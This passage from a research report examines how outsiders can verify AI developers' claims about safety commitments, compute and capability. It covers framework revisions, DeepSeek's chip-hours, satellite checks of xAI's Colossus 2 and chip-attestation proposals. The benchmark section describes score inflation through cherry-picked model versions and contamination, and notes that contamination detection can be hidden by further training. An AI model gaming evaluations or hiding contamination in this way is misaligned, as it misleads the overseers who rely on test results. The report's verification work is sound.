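The new administration disliked both diversity and climate policies, but companies' annual reports changed much more on diversity. *Sentiment and Sustainability* (Artiga Gonzalez, Calluzzo and Gopal, 2025) counted words in the annual reports of S&P 1500 companies. Diversity terms fell from 76.6 to 57.9 per report, or 24%. Climate and environmental terms fell from 37.6 to 36.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Official hostility alone therefore doesn't predict which words will disappear. The paper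 suggests that foreign investors and regulators may still have wanted to read about climate.

Companies also had a new legal reason to edit what they wrote about diversity. An executive order of January 2025 required federal contractors to certify that their DEI programmes were lawful. As Goudy and colleagues explain, a company that certified falsely could face triple damages and lose its government contracts. A careful lawyer would have shortened the diversity section whatever the directors believed. That is still political pressure, but readers can infer little about anyone's private beliefs from the edited text.

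Some of the change began before the new government took office. Michigan Public (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis from April 2024, which found that dozens of companies had already altered their descriptions of diversity programmes. Comparing only 2024 with 2025 would wrongly attribute all of the change to the new government.

Two AI developers were among the companies that changed their wording. Google removed references to diversity from its annual report in February 2025, the same day it told employees it was ending some hiring targets. Meta had stated in its 2024 report that 45.4% of its employees came from underrepresented groups. Artiga Gonzalez and colleagues quote the following year's report, in which Meta omits the figures and says it had changed its programmes "in light of the shifting legal and policy landscape". A deletion is evidence of falsification only if what the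 deleted text described still exists. Both companies changed their policies along with their wording, so the new text may have been accurate.

### Archived versions of developers' pages

The simplest way to apply this to AI developers is to save their policy pages and model documentation at regular intervals and compare each version with the last. *Silent Revision* (2026) does this for developers' safety frameworks. It classifies each important change by whether it weakened a commitment and whether the developer announced it.

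OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework but left out a new footnote. The footnote says that altered or compressed copies of a model below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI did list a change that looks more embarrassing, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. So although OpenAI might have hoped that nobody would notice the footnote, whoever wrote the list may simply have thought it too minor to mention.

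Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally from version 3 of its framework. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and did not explain why. A smaller change in another framework replaced a statement that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning simulated attacks, with one that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Counting words like "risk" and "safety" would not reveal that change.

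*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a developer could simplify its public documents while improving its internal processes, or do the reverse, so a weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker practice. Practice can be checked separately, as in the NIH study, where Xie and colleagues looked up the clinical trials linked to projects whose grant summaries had stopped naming a population. About 4.5% of the active trials had stopped early or been suspended, compared with 2.5% where the summary was unchanged, and chance could explain the difference. The summaries had changed much more than the trials. For a developer that deletes a promise of outside testing, the equivalent check would be to ask the outside testers whether they still have access.

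Existing archives cover only part of what such a study would need. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* recorded the terms of 48 AI services twice a day from September 2023, but its listed end date is 1 December 2025, before the 2026 events most worth studying. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial tracker, follows the policies of 59 AI platforms. Its recent entries include a new company name and a new date alongside Anthropic's restructured usage policy, so readers still have to pick out the changes that matter.

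### Transparency indexes and audits of promises

To build an index, researchers write a list of yes-or-no questions, search each company's publications for the answers and add up the points. Wan and colleagues built their transparency index this way and found that companies disclose less about compute than about capability. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* uses the same method to score 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration.

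The average company scored 53% on the audit's 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But some of those companies may guard their weights well and have good reasons not to describe how.

The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the change of government, so scoring the same companies again on the same 30 indicators would allow a before-and-after comparison. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, audited promises that 16 companies had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul and concluded that companies had fallen short. Its report came out in February 2025, so the report could also serve as an early baseline.

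In *Unmitigated?*, the broadest survey of risk disclosures, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

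Political self-censorship is a weak explanation for why the documents so rarely mention frightening subjects. The American government had been objecting to talk of discrimination at least as loudly, and Saeri and colleagues collected most of the documents in early 2026, a year into its campaign. If fear of officials had shaped the documents, mentions of discrimination should have become scarce too. A more ordinary explanation is that companies have faced lawsuits over discrimination for decades and know how to write about it. The sample also leaves out developers that were not listed on a stock exchange in December 2025, including Anthropic, whose staff often discuss misalignment. Because the study took a single snapshot, its figures can't show whether companies have become more or less willing to mention a risk.

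Scores of this kind depend on what companies choose to write, so they can be badly misleading. The NIH calculates its spending on minority health research with software that analyzes grant summaries. Xie and colleagues found that 99.4% of continuing projects stayed in that category when their summaries were unchanged, but only 15.7% did when the summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The projects that dropped out of the count were still funded. A developer that deleted a paragraph about its safety tests would likewise lose points on an index, even if it ran the same tests as before.

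### The same developer before different audiences

A second design compares what a developer tells investors, regulators and the public. It has one great advantage, which the notation from earlier makes clear. A statement S is the sum of private belief B, political pressure P, commercial pressure C and error E. If an executive answers the same question for senators and for investors in the same week, B is the same both times. Subtracting one answer from the other gives

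S(senators) − S(investors) = [P(senators) − P(investors)] + [C(senators) − C(investors)] + [E(senators) − E(investors)]

Suppose an executive tells senators that the chance of a catastrophe is 15% and, at the same time, tells investors that it is 5% (invented figures). Her private belief is the same in both cases, so a change of mind can't explain the ten-point gap, though the comparison doesn't show which answer is closer to what she believes. If the gap had been ten points for two years and shrank to two points just after the government punished a rival for alarmism, political pressure would be a good explanation, because the usual difference between the two audiences was there throughout and so couldn't explain the change.

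Officials can also read interviews and investor documents. If the executive fears them equally in every setting, P is the same in both answers and drops out along with B. The comparison then can't be used to detect the pressure, however strong it is. It works best when she expects one of the answers to stay private, but outsiders rarely see such answers unless somebody leaks them, as happened with Amodei's message to his staff.

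Researchers do not seem to have made this comparison systematically for AI developers. ControlAI's list rarely pairs answers to the same question, and a list made up only of contradictions can't show how common they are. In a fairer study, researchers would choose the questions in advance and include every answer, consistent or not. The documents Saeri and colleagues gathered would be a reasonable starting point, because they include an annual report from every company as well as material written for other readers.

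### Counting words before and after a shock

In the third design, a researcher counts politically sensitive words and neutral words before and after a dated event. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which tracks OpenAI's use of "ethics", "safety" and "alignment", notes that studies following a single developer's vocabulary over time are rare.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Anthropic wrote less about danger after the export-control directive of June 2026. The numbers below are invented and show uses per 10,000 words.

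| | Four months before | Four months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive words ("catastrophe", "extinction") | 12 | 6 | −50% |
| Neutral words ("software", "customer") | 40 | 30 | −25% |

The neutral words also became rarer, perhaps because the company published more technical papers and fewer product announcements. Adjusted for that, sensitive words were at (6/12) / (30/40) = 0.67 of the expected level, or about a third below it. The researcher could then repeat the calculation for another developer to see whether the whole industry had changed.

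This comparison measures the effect of the directive only if both sets of words would have changed by the same proportion without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researcher can check whether they changed together in earlier years. The economics papers did fairly well on this check, but the diversity language in company filings probably would not, since companies were already changing it in 2024.

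The date has to be right, and nothing else important should have happened around it. June 2026 is a poor month for this because Anthropic also announced that it had filed for a share offering, and in July it disclosed several cybersecurity incidents. If its staff had seen the directive coming, they might have become more careful in May, and the "before" figure would already be too low. Running the same calculation on dates when nothing happened is a useful check. If sensitive words often fall by a third in an ordinary month, the fall after the directive is weak evidence that the directive had an effect.

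The pressure must also not affect how often the neutral words are used. "Safeguard" would be a bad choice because a senior official said the directive was about weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. Even "customer" might become more common if the company replaced talk of danger with talk of business, which would make the use of sensitive words seem to have fallen further than it did.

Words can have several meanings, and their meanings can change. Rohner and colleagues found no fall when they counted every flagged word regardless of context, because economists use "equity" for shares and "bias" for a statistical error. They found the fall only after a language model had sorted the uses by subject. Artiga Gonzalez and colleagues' list of diversity words included "exclude", which companies also use when discussing their accounts. The problem is worse in AI. "Superintelligence" used to be a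 word for something to worry about, but Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their name for AI, so a developer that adopted the official term would appear much more alarmed in a word count.

The researcher should also choose the words to search for before she looks at the results. In December 2025 the NIH introduced a new screening list of at least 235 terms, which officials reportedly compiled from words common in the grants they had terminated that year. Using that list to test whether sensitive words led to termination would be circular. For that test, Xie and colleagues instead used a list that Senate committee staff had published in October 2024.

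Finally, the method needs enough documents of the same kind. A technical report on a new model contains more about danger than a job advertisement, so it should be compared with the previous model's report. But few developers publish many such reports. With 20 documents before the event and 20 after, the margin of error on a change in the share that mention catastrophe could be as large as 31 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 190 documents in each period. Rohner and colleagues had some 15,000 American papers and still got a borderline result. The method is therefore more promising for tens of thousands of social media posts by AI staff than for a few dozen official documents.

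### Other reasons for a change in wording

Even a clear change in wording that coincides with political pressure may have nothing to do with the government. According to Governance Intelligence, a survey by the law firm A&O Shearman linked the fall in diversity language to changed priorities in the executive branch, but also to fear of lawsuits, shifting investor sentiment and new policies at the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. These all changed at about the same time.

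AI developers also release new products every few months. A model that is much better at hacking needs a longer section on cybersecurity, so words about danger may become more common just when a government is discouraging them. Comparing models with similar test scores would help, as would checking whether the developer still describes the same score in the same terms. If it called one model's result "concerning" in the spring and an equally good result "encouraging" in the autumn, the new model's abilities can't explain the change in wording.

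New evidence can change a developer's mind, and a developer with reassuring evidence usually wants to publish it. A milder tone is therefore less suspicious when it comes with new test results. This is only a rough guide, because the developer may have to withhold results that would help hackers or competitors.

New lawyers tend to change wording throughout a document. If "will" becomes "may" in the passages on patents and office leases as well as those on catastrophic risk, the most likely cause is a cautious legal department. Political pressure should affect fewer passages, mostly those on subjects that officials have complained about.

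Anthropic's preparation to go public is the hardest rival explanation to exclude for changes in its 2026 statements, because it lasted from June into the autumn and affected nearly everything the company published. Securities rules limit what a company may say before a share offering, and investors are a new audience to please. OpenAI and Google are a useful comparison because they were not preparing first share sales on the same timetable, but the government had not ordered them to withdraw their best models either, so a difference between Anthropic and the other two could come from the directive or from the share offering. The subjects on which Anthropic's statements changed might help to separate the two causes. A share offering should make a company more careful about revenue forecasts and release dates as well as danger, whereas the directive gave Anthropic a reason to be careful about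 safeguards in particular.

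## Physical and arithmetic checks on compute claims

Lawyers and share offerings can influence what a developer writes about its computing power without changing how many chips it has or how much electricity they use. To check such a claim, an outsider needs a physical proxy, a measurable quantity that tracks the claimed figure and is hard for the claimant to alter. Economists have used night-time light this way to estimate how much governments exaggerate their economic growth.

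### Night-time light and official growth

Countries tend to get brighter at night as their economies grow, and a government can invent a growth figure much more easily than it can light up its territory. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared official growth with the light that American military weather satellites recorded. The study covered 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary.

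Martinez did not assume that light measures an economy exactly. His regression estimates how much official growth goes with a given growth in light, and whether the answer depends on how authoritarian the country is. In simplified form,

growth in reported GDP = (a + b × autocracy) × growth in light

where a is the relationship in the freest countries and "autocracy" is a score based on the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights. If light tracked real activity equally well everywhere and all governments reported equally honestly, b would be zero. Martinez found that it was positive. Suppose that a 10% increase in light goes with reported growth of 3% in democracies and 4.05% in autocracies (invented figures). The second number is 35% higher than the first, and 35% is Martinez's estimate of how much autocracies overstate their yearly growth.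 A true rate of 2% would become an official 2.7%. The method treats democracies as honest, so if they exaggerate too, the real overstatement is larger.

Martinez's result held after he allowed for many differences between economies, including structure and level of development, that could give autocracies more growth for the same increase in light without any exaggeration. He also found that the gap was wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks. The most persuasive detail is in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, which reports that autocracies inflated public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check, but not trade figures, which their trading partners can. A difference in street lighting probably wouldn't produce that pattern.

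Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, raise the more general problem that the relationship between light and growth isn't stable. In China and Indonesia it is stronger in cities than in the countryside, and stronger for provinces than for the smaller districts within them. In the United States both patterns are reversed, and the country has been getting darker while its economy grows. The older satellite data that Martinez used also contain measurement errors. When Gibson and colleagues reran the best-known earlier study of light and growth, they found that light explained 21% of the variation within countries over time, not 77%.

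They mainly criticize researchers who apply one place's light-to-growth ratio to another, which Martinez did not do. Still, some of his b could reflect differences in how autocracies and democracies build their cities. The 35% is also an average over many governments and years, so it isn't suitable for correcting one country's figure for one year.

### DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours

Compute claims are more closely tied to physical facts, because the number of calculations needed to train a model can be estimated fairly closely from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The best-known test case was DeepSeek's claim about its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time in hours on Nvidia's H800 chip and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour.

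| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from raw text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training it to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which makes it a useful assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. The company said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours, for a total of 2,664,000 chip-hours. On the 2,048 chips it reported using, this would have taken 54 days, which matches the "less than two months" in its report. This consistency doesn't prove the figures are true, because a company that carefully invented them would also have made them agree.

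A better check starts from the model itself. For each token, a model does about two operations with each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only a small part of itself, 37 billion parameters, for any one token. The total is therefore

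6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours are about 10 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip would have had to do about 330 trillion operations a second. The H800's peak is about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. A third of the peak is plausible, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation by mistake would give a speed six times the peak, and lead to the wrong conclusion that DeepSeek had lied.

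Other developers' figures are similar. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists Apertus, a Swiss model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, as taking about 6 million hours on comparable chips to train on about 15 trillion tokens. That works out at 290 trillion operations a second per chip. DeepSeek's total is not unusually small either. OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters, took 2.1 million hours on the H100, the chip from which Nvidia derived the H800.

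This arithmetic can only rule out large lies. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process up to twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. At that peak speed, the training would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours, so only a claim below that would be physically impossible. Outsiders can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek published them, but they can't count the training tokens. If the company had used 20 trillion tokens and 3.8 million GPU-hours, and had understated both by the same proportion, the calculated speed per chip would be the same.

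*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates the token count another way, using the rule of thumb that a developer gets the most from its chips by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. For V3, that is 13.4 trillion tokens. The paper's formulas then predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. This is mildly reassuring, but developers often ignore the rule. Apertus, for example, used more than 200 tokens per parameter.

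Better support comes from researchers who tried DeepSeek's methods. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, American universities soon reproduced some of the research results, and American companies began adapting the techniques. The companies would have had little reason to do so if DeepSeek had made up its efficiency gains.

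### What the 5.6 million dollars left out

DeepSeek's $5.576 million cost figure covers only the final, successful training run. It leaves out staff, chip purchases, and the hundreds of earlier experiments. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the figure is a hypothetical rental bill rather than a sum the company paid.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and a weaker chip called the H20. If so, V3's final run used about 4% of these chips for two months. Calling $1.6 billion the cost of V3 would be just as misleading, because DeepSeek shares the chips with its parent company,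 the hedge fund High-Flyer, and also uses them for other research and for serving customers. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, so its estimates are harder to check than DeepSeek's own figure.

DeepSeek published no compute figure in the January 2025 paper on its next model, R1. Patel and colleagues think the company left it out deliberately, because it would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people supposed. DeepSeek certainly knew the figure and had published the equivalent one for its previous model a month earlier, so this omission is more informative than most. But DeepSeek had just surprised its competitors, so it also had commercial reasons to stop explaining how it built its models.

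CSIS does not think DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was deceptive, because the company's paper was "extremely clear" about what it included. Readers left out that qualification as they repeated the figure. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips. Most of the distortion seems to have been unintended error (E in the notation used earlier), although it presumably suited DeepSeek.

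People in Washington and Beijing then used the number for opposite ends. Chinese state-owned media presented DeepSeek's success as proof that the country could break through American restrictions, and some American commentators dismissed it as a propaganda operation. Gregory Allen, the author of the CSIS report, told a House subcommittee in April 2025, in testimony published as *DeepSeek*, that comparing $5 million with the hundreds of millions American companies spend was "not an apples-to-apples fair comparison". He wanted Congress to give more money to the agency that enforces export controls. (He also said that the figure excluded post-training. DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 hours of it, but that is only 0.2% of the total.)

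CSIS reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

### Which chips DeepSeek used

The arithmetic that supports DeepSeek's hours cannot show whether the company used legal chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the export controls of October 2022. It calculates as fast as the H100, so 2.788 million hours would be equally plausible on either chip. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China for about a year, but never H100s. As Allen told the subcommittee, a company that said it used H100s would be admitting to breaking American law, so DeepSeek had a reason to name the H800 whichever chip it used.

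The best evidence that DeepSeek told the truth about V3 is the model's design. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of the company's innovations reduce communication between chips, which is the H800's weakness. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop them. This suggests that DeepSeek had many H800s, but it doesn't rule out other chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the company also had about 10,000 H100s.

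The dispute later moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips after Hopper, which cannot be exported to China without an American licence. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Blackwell chips. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters the same thing and said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of American chips before release. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and neither The Information nor the official provided evidence that outsiders could examine.

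DeepSeek released its V4 model in April. In November the engineer Will DePue published evidence about which chips developers had used in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer sets a model's parameters to random numbers, and the pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. A faint trace of the pattern survives training. DePue recovered this trace from the published parameters of many models and searched for the combination of chip and settings that would reproduce it.

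V3 matched Hopper, as DeepSeek had said, although the method can't tell an H800 from an H100. The two versions of V4 matched Blackwell. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so luck alone should produce a match of about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation). He linked six models from four Chinese developers to Blackwell, and the best evidence for each was at least 49 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

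This evidence is much stronger than an anonymous official's word. One small gap is that it identifies only the chip that produced the random starting numbers, and DeepSeek could in principle have trained the model on other chips. A larger gap is that the method can't show where the chips were, and Chinese companies can generally rent Nvidia chips in other countries legally. DeepSeek may have broken no rule if V4's chips were in Malaysia, but Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia would have needed a licence, and nobody has reported one. The method may also stop working now that developers know about it, since they could probably generate the random numbers on a different machine.

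DeepSeek has told investors that it wants to depend less on Nvidia. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang called using more domestic chips for training a major priority and expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter. That plan would please Beijing, which presses companies to buy Chinese chips, but the expected delivery date also implies that Huawei had not yet delivered many.

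Comparisons between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's depend heavily on the chip model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checked a comparison Liang made in leaked remarks and found that the arithmetic broadly supported it. By its estimate, 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips match 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells. But it takes 4.5 to 5.1 chips from the newer 950 series to match one Blackwell, so 16,000 of those would match only 3,100 to 3,600. A developer could therefore truthfully announce a cluster of "16,000 Ascend chips" and still leave readers unsure of its computing power by a factor of 1.7.

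Job advertisements provide a more modest check. A company that wants engineers who can program Nvidia chips has to say so, even if it would like the government to believe it doesn't use them. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* looked at six developers, including DeepSeek, and found that they still relied on Nvidia but were exploring domestic alternatives.

### Measuring data centres from above

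In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, had launched the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis. Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world* reports that he expected its power use to rise to 1.5 gigawatts by April.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat sits outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can see it. The research group Epoch AI counts the chillers and fans in satellite images and estimates how much heat they can remove, which gives an upper limit on the power of the chips inside. It also uses building permits and other public sources, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In January, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the images showed only about 350 megawatts of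 cooling, roughly a third of what Musk's claim of 1 gigawatt required.

Epoch later worked out a fuller timeline, in *Colossus 2*.

| | Musk's figure | Epoch's estimate of power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1,000 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 1,500 MW (forecast) | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | – | 946 MW |
| Early 2027 | – | 1,531 MW (projection) |

Musk was therefore about five months early with the first figure and, if Epoch's projection is right, will have been nearly a year early with the second. "Gigawatt-scale" might have described the planned size, but the forecast that power use would *increase* to 1.5 gigawatts by April suggests he was describing the present. Commercial motives could explain the exaggeration without any political pressure, and Musk has a long history of giving optimistic dates.

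Epoch's estimates aren't fully independent of the company, because they draw on a securities filing by SpaceX, which owns the site, for the size of each group of chips. The filing describes the first group as about 110,000 processors using about 210 megawatts. But the images and a separate count are consistent with the filing. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reported 119 chillers on the site in August 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts, and Epoch counted 121 in September.

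The same images would be of little use for checking DeepSeek. The filing's figures imply 1.9 kilowatts per processor. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger version of V4 needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. At the same rate, these would draw less than 5 megawatts, which about three of the Memphis chillers could cool. Such a cluster could fit in an ordinary industrial building, where nobody would notice it in satellite images. DeepSeek also keeps its chips in several places, according to Patel and colleagues.

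Satellite images don't show who is using a data centre. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis with 340 megawatts of power for computing, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity. An observer who assumed that Musk's companies used every chip they owned would have overestimated their computing power and underestimated Anthropic's. Images of chillers also don't show whether the chips below them are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats images as one tool among several for monitoring future agreements on AI.

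### Chips that record their own work

Researchers have proposed building chips that record how much computation they do. In the simplest version, each chip counts its own operations and signs the total with a secret key that its owner can't read or copy. A developer could then publish the signed totals alongside its claim, and anyone could check that the totals came from real chips and hadn't been altered.

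A signed total shows how much work a chip did, but not which model it worked on. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to show this in 2023. From time to time, every chip would store a short fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, including the data and the order in which the model saw it. An inspector would then pick some chips at random and ask the developer to show where in the run each fingerprint came from. To make sure that the record was real, she would repeat a small part of the training and see whether it led to the same result. (The match might not be exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently, so she would have to allow for small discrepancies.)

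Random inspection is efficient. Suppose a developer owns 50,000 chips and used 2,048 of them for a run it didn't declare. An inspector who examined 100 chips at random would have a 98% chance of picking at least one that took part, and the developer wouldn't have to publish its data or its model.

Another proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted computer. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip replies within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is farther away, because networks are often slow. The check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was still in the region, but not that its user was Malaysian.

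No major developer appears to have backed a public compute claim with proof of this kind. Nvidia and other chipmakers would have to add most of the features to new chips, and the millions of older chips would still lack them. The owner has physical access to the chip and could try to extract the key, so the hardware must resist a well-funded attacker.

Even with perfect hardware, large claims would be easier to prove than small ones. A developer that says it used 100,000 chips can show a signature from each. To prove that it used only 2,048, it would have to show that no others took part, which is possible only if the inspector has a complete list of its chips. Exaggeration for prestige would therefore be fairly easy to expose, but a company hiding smuggled chips would leave them off the list.

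### Hidden and rented chips

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to make such a list. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and others. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the American government's request, and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told officials or reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

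Inspectors can be deceived even when they see the hardware in person. Allen cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who had already sent servers to China when they learned that an inspection was coming. They copied the servers' serial numbers onto other machines and showed those to the inspectors.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. If he is roughly right, an estimate based on legal sales to China, or on data centres inside the country, could miss nearly half of the total. The error for a single developer could be much larger or smaller, because some companies may rent most of their chips abroad and others may rent none.

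### What a correct compute figure leaves open

A developer can report its compute accurately and still leave outsiders with a poor idea of what its model can do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train and performed about as well as V3 or worse. Anyone who had estimated V3's compute from its performance, using Llama as a guide, would have concluded that DeepSeek was hiding about nine-tenths of its chip-hours.

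Most of this difference comes from how many parameters each model was designed to use per token. Llama uses all of its 405 billion, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and training it took 11 times as many hours. DeepSeek didn't need secret chips to train V3 in fewer hours, but an outsider could only have recognised this by examining the model's design. Outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation that vindicated DeepSeek's reported hours for a developer that doesn't publish its parameter counts, and the leading American companies generally don't.

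Compute figures also leave out training that another company paid for. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and so gets some of the benefit of the other company's training without the expense. OpenAI told the New York Times in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, partly because early versions of DeepSeek's models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. The chip-hours in DeepSeek's table could therefore be accurate and still omit some of the computing that contributed to V3's performance.

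## Independent tests of capability and risk claims

Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek's V3 and test it. Outsiders can also test models that a developer keeps on its own computers, by paying to use them over the internet. This makes claims about a model's capability easier to check than claims about the compute used to train it. But two honest testers often get different scores for the same model, so a low score from an outsider doesn't by itself show that the developer exaggerated.

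### Why two testers get different scores

A model's score depends partly on the prompt, the software that lets the model run code or open files, and how long the model may work. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, and it thinks these three factors are the likely reason. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it therefore first checked that it could reproduce the developer's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A tester who can't match any of a developer's scores may have set the model up badly.

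Chance matters too. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

The number of attempts can matter much more. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time will solve it at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If a developer can pick out the right answer, it can report a score close to 78% beside a rival's 40% for a single attempt.

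A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose it gives 500 questions to each of ten equally good versions, which would all average 70% on tests of this kind. Luck alone spreads their scores by about 2 points around 70%, and the best of the ten will typically get 73%. Using a different version for each benchmark, as LeCun said Meta's team did with Llama 4, can inflate every reported score in this way.

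The hardest problem to rule out is contamination, where the model saw the test questions during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave a maths version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 the first 60% of the text of problems from the popular benchmark MATH-500. The model supplied the rest word for word in more than half of cases, while Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in fewer than 4%. Qwen2.5 couldn't complete any problems published after its release. Researchers had been reporting that Qwen2.5 got better at maths even when they rewarded it at random. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data*, only correct feedback reliably helped on newly created problems.

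This doesn't show that Alibaba cheated, since MATH-500's problems are widely available online and a developer that trains on internet data will pick them up. But a developer that wanted to cheat would probably not be caught. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions and then tried to detect that they had done so. Most detection methods did little better than guessing when the questions and worked solutions were added as the last step in training an advanced reasoning model. If they were added earlier, a short further round of training hid most of the traces.

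A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if it has not seen the questions before. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that on three well-known benchmarks, search agents came across the test with its answers for about 3% of questions. That small share is enough to reverse the ranking of two models a couple of points apart.

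The usual remedy is to write new questions or keep the questions secret. But new questions stop being new within months, and when the questions are secret, everyone else has to trust the tester.

### K2 Think and the problems it had already seen

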